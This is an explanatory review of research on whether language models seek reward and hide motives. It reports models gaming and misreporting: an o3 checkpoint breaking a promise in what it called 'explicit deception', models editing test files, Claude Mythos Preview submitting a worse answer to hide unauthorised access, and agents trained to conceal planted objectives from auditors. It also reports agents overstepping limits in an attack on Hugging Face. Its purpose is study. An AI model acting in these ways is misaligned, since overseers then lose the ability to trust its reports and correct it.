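Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented news articles, company memos and academic papers that presented their grader's unusual tastes as established fact. They did not tell the models about these tastes directly, because a capable model might have disbelieved the claim or suspected a test. The documents never described AI systems acting on the tastes, because a model might then have copied the behaviour without caring about the grader.

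Most of the experiments concerned trivial points of programming style. In the language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop that takes several lines or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops, while another copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

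gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

R is the share of programs in which a copy uses comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model favours users.

The documents need to describe two parties who disagree, because when early experiments described only one party's preference, models inferred everyone else's. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leaders must support EU law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cared only about users might assume that they want whatever the grader rewards, unless it has learned that they want the opposite.

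Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The original model already favoured the grader, and the extra training may have been too weak to reverse this tendency. Comparisons between two versions of a model are therefore more trustworthy than a single score.

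### Promises that depended on the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They came from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of a point of style, a pair of parties and a direction of disagreement between them. There were three points of style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law, which the researchers expected to matter least to the models.

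Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader disagreed with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on some of the others. Højmark and colleagues directly examined whether later checkpoints were better at remembering the documents, along with several other explanations, and none accounted for the results. The steadiness of the other gaps is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because a model with no motive to satisfy users or comply with EU law would not gain one by remembering the documents better.

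They then replaced programming style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to break the promise or fail at its programming task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the task finished | Gap |
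|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it dishonest. But when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it almost stopped breaking promises, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. In a second test, the model would face bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did in this test too.

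In one run, the late checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leaders regarded broken commitments as failures. It then wrote that the grader would run the program's tests, described its own plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the reasoning was this open.

Training that taught models to cheat also widened the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the models' use of comprehensions on short Python tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers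 already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster, which gives the measure some independent support.

The invented documents did not mention editing test files, and a habit of editing them would not make a model change how it builds lists. So the result for gpt-oss-120b is hard to explain if training gave it only a narrow disposition to cheat in familiar ways. It fits better with the hypothesis that the model had learned to work out what a grader will reward.

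### Implanted beliefs and recognised tests

The checkpoints had no safety training, so these results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The results also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, would have affected the checkpoints more than the grader did.

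The method also requires retraining a model on the documents, which could change more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues assume that it did not, but they did not compare the original and retrained models on a broad range of unrelated tasks. On complicated tasks, the retrained models often failed to recall what they had learned. A small gap could therefore mean that the grader does not influence a model's behavior, or that the model did not recall the documents.

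A reward-seeking model might also recognise the experiment. Højmark and colleagues give an example of a model that noticed it had to choose between users and a grader, and appeared loyal to the users only because it expected graders to reward that choice. Training on documents is supposed to avoid this problem, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it will always work, since more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

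The same difficulty affects any test of motives that relies on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that is strongly motivated to pass also has the most reason to look for signs of a test.

### Is reward the model's final goal?

A model could pursue reward for its own sake, or because a good score stops training from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition covers both. The imagined agent that went to corner A of a grid to protect its goal of reaching corner B would go to corner C if it learned that training now rewarded C. An agent that pursued only reward would go there too, so the difference in behavior between the two sets of beliefs would be the same for both agents.

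To tell whether a model wants reward for its own sake or seeks it to protect another goal, a tester would need a case in which the grader still gives scores but the scores no longer affect anything else. Suppose a model is told that its training has ended permanently and that nobody will read its scores. If it wanted reward for its own sake, it would keep trying to score well, but if it had been protecting another goal, it would have no further reason to. The test would work only if the model believed what it was told, and a cautious model protecting a goal would have good reason to doubt it.

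The gap also doesn't rule out the persona account of learned goals. A model might play an ambitious employee who does whatever earns a good appraisal, and that character would change its behaviour if it heard that the appraisers had changed their minds.

### Signs of grader awareness in other models

Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from several Anthropic system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader might check and adjusted its work accordingly. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A motive to score highly doesn't fully explain this, since the model gave up some of its score to hide its access to the answers.

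Models can also think about graders without writing about them. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in some runs they must have taken such actions without writing about graders. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the instructions nor the model mentioned grading.

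Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat at from those that were not. When they suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. But the representation might have been a belief rather than a goal. A student who loves chemistry would also do worse in an exam if she forgot what examiners look for.

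METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has investigated motives in real incidents as well as in tests. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This interest in the scorer fits reward-seeking, but an agent determined to complete its task by any means might have been just as interested.

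METR sometimes uses "motive" in a weaker sense. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the term covers whether agents might attempt harmful actions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. An agent could have such a motive briefly, because of something peculiar about one task, without having any lasting goal that its developers did not intend.

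### Finding an objective that someone planted

Nobody knows for certain what motives the o3 checkpoints had, so nobody can check a tester's description of them. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by giving a language model a concealed objective and asking other teams to find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises the exercise. Marks's team trained the model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters and assign rewards in training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

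The other teams did not know the objective. They tested the model's behaviour, examined its internal workings and, if they had access, searched its training data. Several teams identified both the objective and the biases the model was exploiting, but the one team without access to the training data failed. So an outside auditor who can only talk to a model may miss something its developers could find.

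A model's developers might also miss a motive that arose by accident. As Højmark and colleagues note, Marks's team used invented documents to teach the model what reward models prefer, which gave auditors incriminating evidence to find. If a model came to care about its grader through millions of small rewards, there might be no document describing the motive.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, in versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess, again in two ways. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

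The auditor was an AI agent, which investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used another language model to write the beginnings of many texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside its usual role as an assistant.

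Results varied widely around these averages. The auditor discovered a concern for animal welfare through ordinary conversation in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, and helped much less with those trained on example conversations. Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped with some models, but one meant to make models more honest reduced the auditor's overall success rate to 22.3%.

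We can't infer from these figures how often an audit would find a motive that nobody had planted. Such a motive might be easier to find, because nobody would have trained the model to deny it, or harder, because it could be vague or appear only in some situations, and auditors would not know there was anything to find. Several of the planted behaviours are also not really goals. A model can flatter people without trying to achieve anything by it, whereas one secretly loyal to a country would have to work out what served that country's interests.

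These experiments show that a language model can have an objective, deny it and hide it from some competent auditors, but they don't show whether models develop concealed objectives that nobody deliberately gave them.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

A model with a lasting goal should choose roughly the same things from one situation to the next. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders because the order of the options can affect the answer.

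They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. In the kind they used, the value a model places on an outcome varies somewhat from one occasion to another, around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that it chooses outcome x over outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

The function Φ uses the bell-shaped normal curve to turn the number in brackets into a probability. If the average value is 1 for x and 0 for y, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such a function fits the model's choices, the more coherent those choices are.

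Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. The figure was below 1% for the largest models, and coherence increased with model size. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models and that some of the values are disturbing, as when models valued themselves above humans.

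Philosophers often object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model chooses a clean river over a new library, it should also choose an even cleaner river over the same library. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote six variations on each, three better and three worse. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes and counted how often improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

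This happened in an average of 59.5% of cases across 16 model configurations, and the best configuration reached 80.1%. Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning switched off, the middle-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 54.1%, the largest 41.3% and the smallest 25.3%. With reasoning on, the smallest version scored 58.2%.

A model fails this test if its tendency to choose an outcome dips even slightly at any of the six steps, even if it rises strongly overall, but passes if the tendency never changes at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, and its choices changed notably little as the outcomes improved. Some of its apparent coherence may come from preferences too strong for small improvements to affect, or from ignoring the improvements.

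Despite these failures, the models' choices were not random. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models preferred the better one 97.3% of the time. An outcome's place in the series also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. The models were more consistent about saving lives and species than about religion or personal freedom, on which human writers disagree. Language models seem to have preferences with a general direction, but these are not ordered well enough to count as a value system in Mazeika's sense. Both studies rely mainly on choices between written descriptions, which may be a poor guide to what a model does during a long task.

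### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If an agent pursued the wrong goal steadily, its mistakes should have a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give a model the same problem many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 4² = 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so its mean squared error, also 16, is all from variance. If a third model alternates between 12 and 16, bias contributes 16 and variance 4, so variance makes up 20% of the total. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they use a similar formula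 for probabilities.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance between attempts. This was not only because harder problems usually take longer reasoning. Among a model's attempts at the same question, the longer ones were less consistent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate.

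The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

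Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like an industrial accident than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The variance they measured supports only the weaker conclusion that a system does not reliably reach a goal. A system can pursue a goal steadily and still get very different results, just as a beginner at chess can try to win every game and lose each one in a different way.

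The tasks were also unlikely to reveal the kind of motive Højmark and colleagues studied. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had rewarded roughly what developers wanted on such tasks. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to come to dominate as models improve. In the programming tasks, error meant failing tests, so a model that cheated to pass every test would have had no error to analyse.

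Averaging several answers to the same question can also reduce inconsistency, since it divides the variance by the number of answers. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this because it can't undo its actions and try again, but it may be able to check its plan before acting.

### Which motives have researchers found?

The late o3 checkpoint provides the best evidence of an unintended motive. It kept or broke its promise depending on its beliefs about the grader, against the wishes it attributed to OpenAI's leaders. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have led it to break the promise regardless of what the grader rewarded. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b is a less clear case because Redwood wanted a model that cheated so that people could study it. But the training also made the model defer to graders on matters unrelated to editing tests.

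Researchers deliberately planted the clearest examples of hidden motives, so those motives were not unintended. The late o3 checkpoint's motive was often clear from its written reasoning, so it was hidden only from people who saw only the finished work. Claude Fable 5 comes closer to having a hidden motive that nobody intended, because its unspoken representation of the grader affected its behaviour, but Anthropic's experiment did not establish whether the model wanted the grader's approval. There is no equally strong case of a model concealing a lasting, accidental goal from its developers. This is only modestly reassuring, because even the best automated auditor missed a planted behaviour in 42% of its runs.

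The studies of preferences and errors show neither kind of motive. Mazeika and colleagues found preferences that developers presumably did not want, such as valuing AI above people, but a preference between two sentences becomes a motive only if it guides what the model does. Hägele and colleagues found errors without a consistent direction on tasks that were unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. A model could make inconsistent errors on difficult science questions and still reliably do whatever it predicted its grader would reward.
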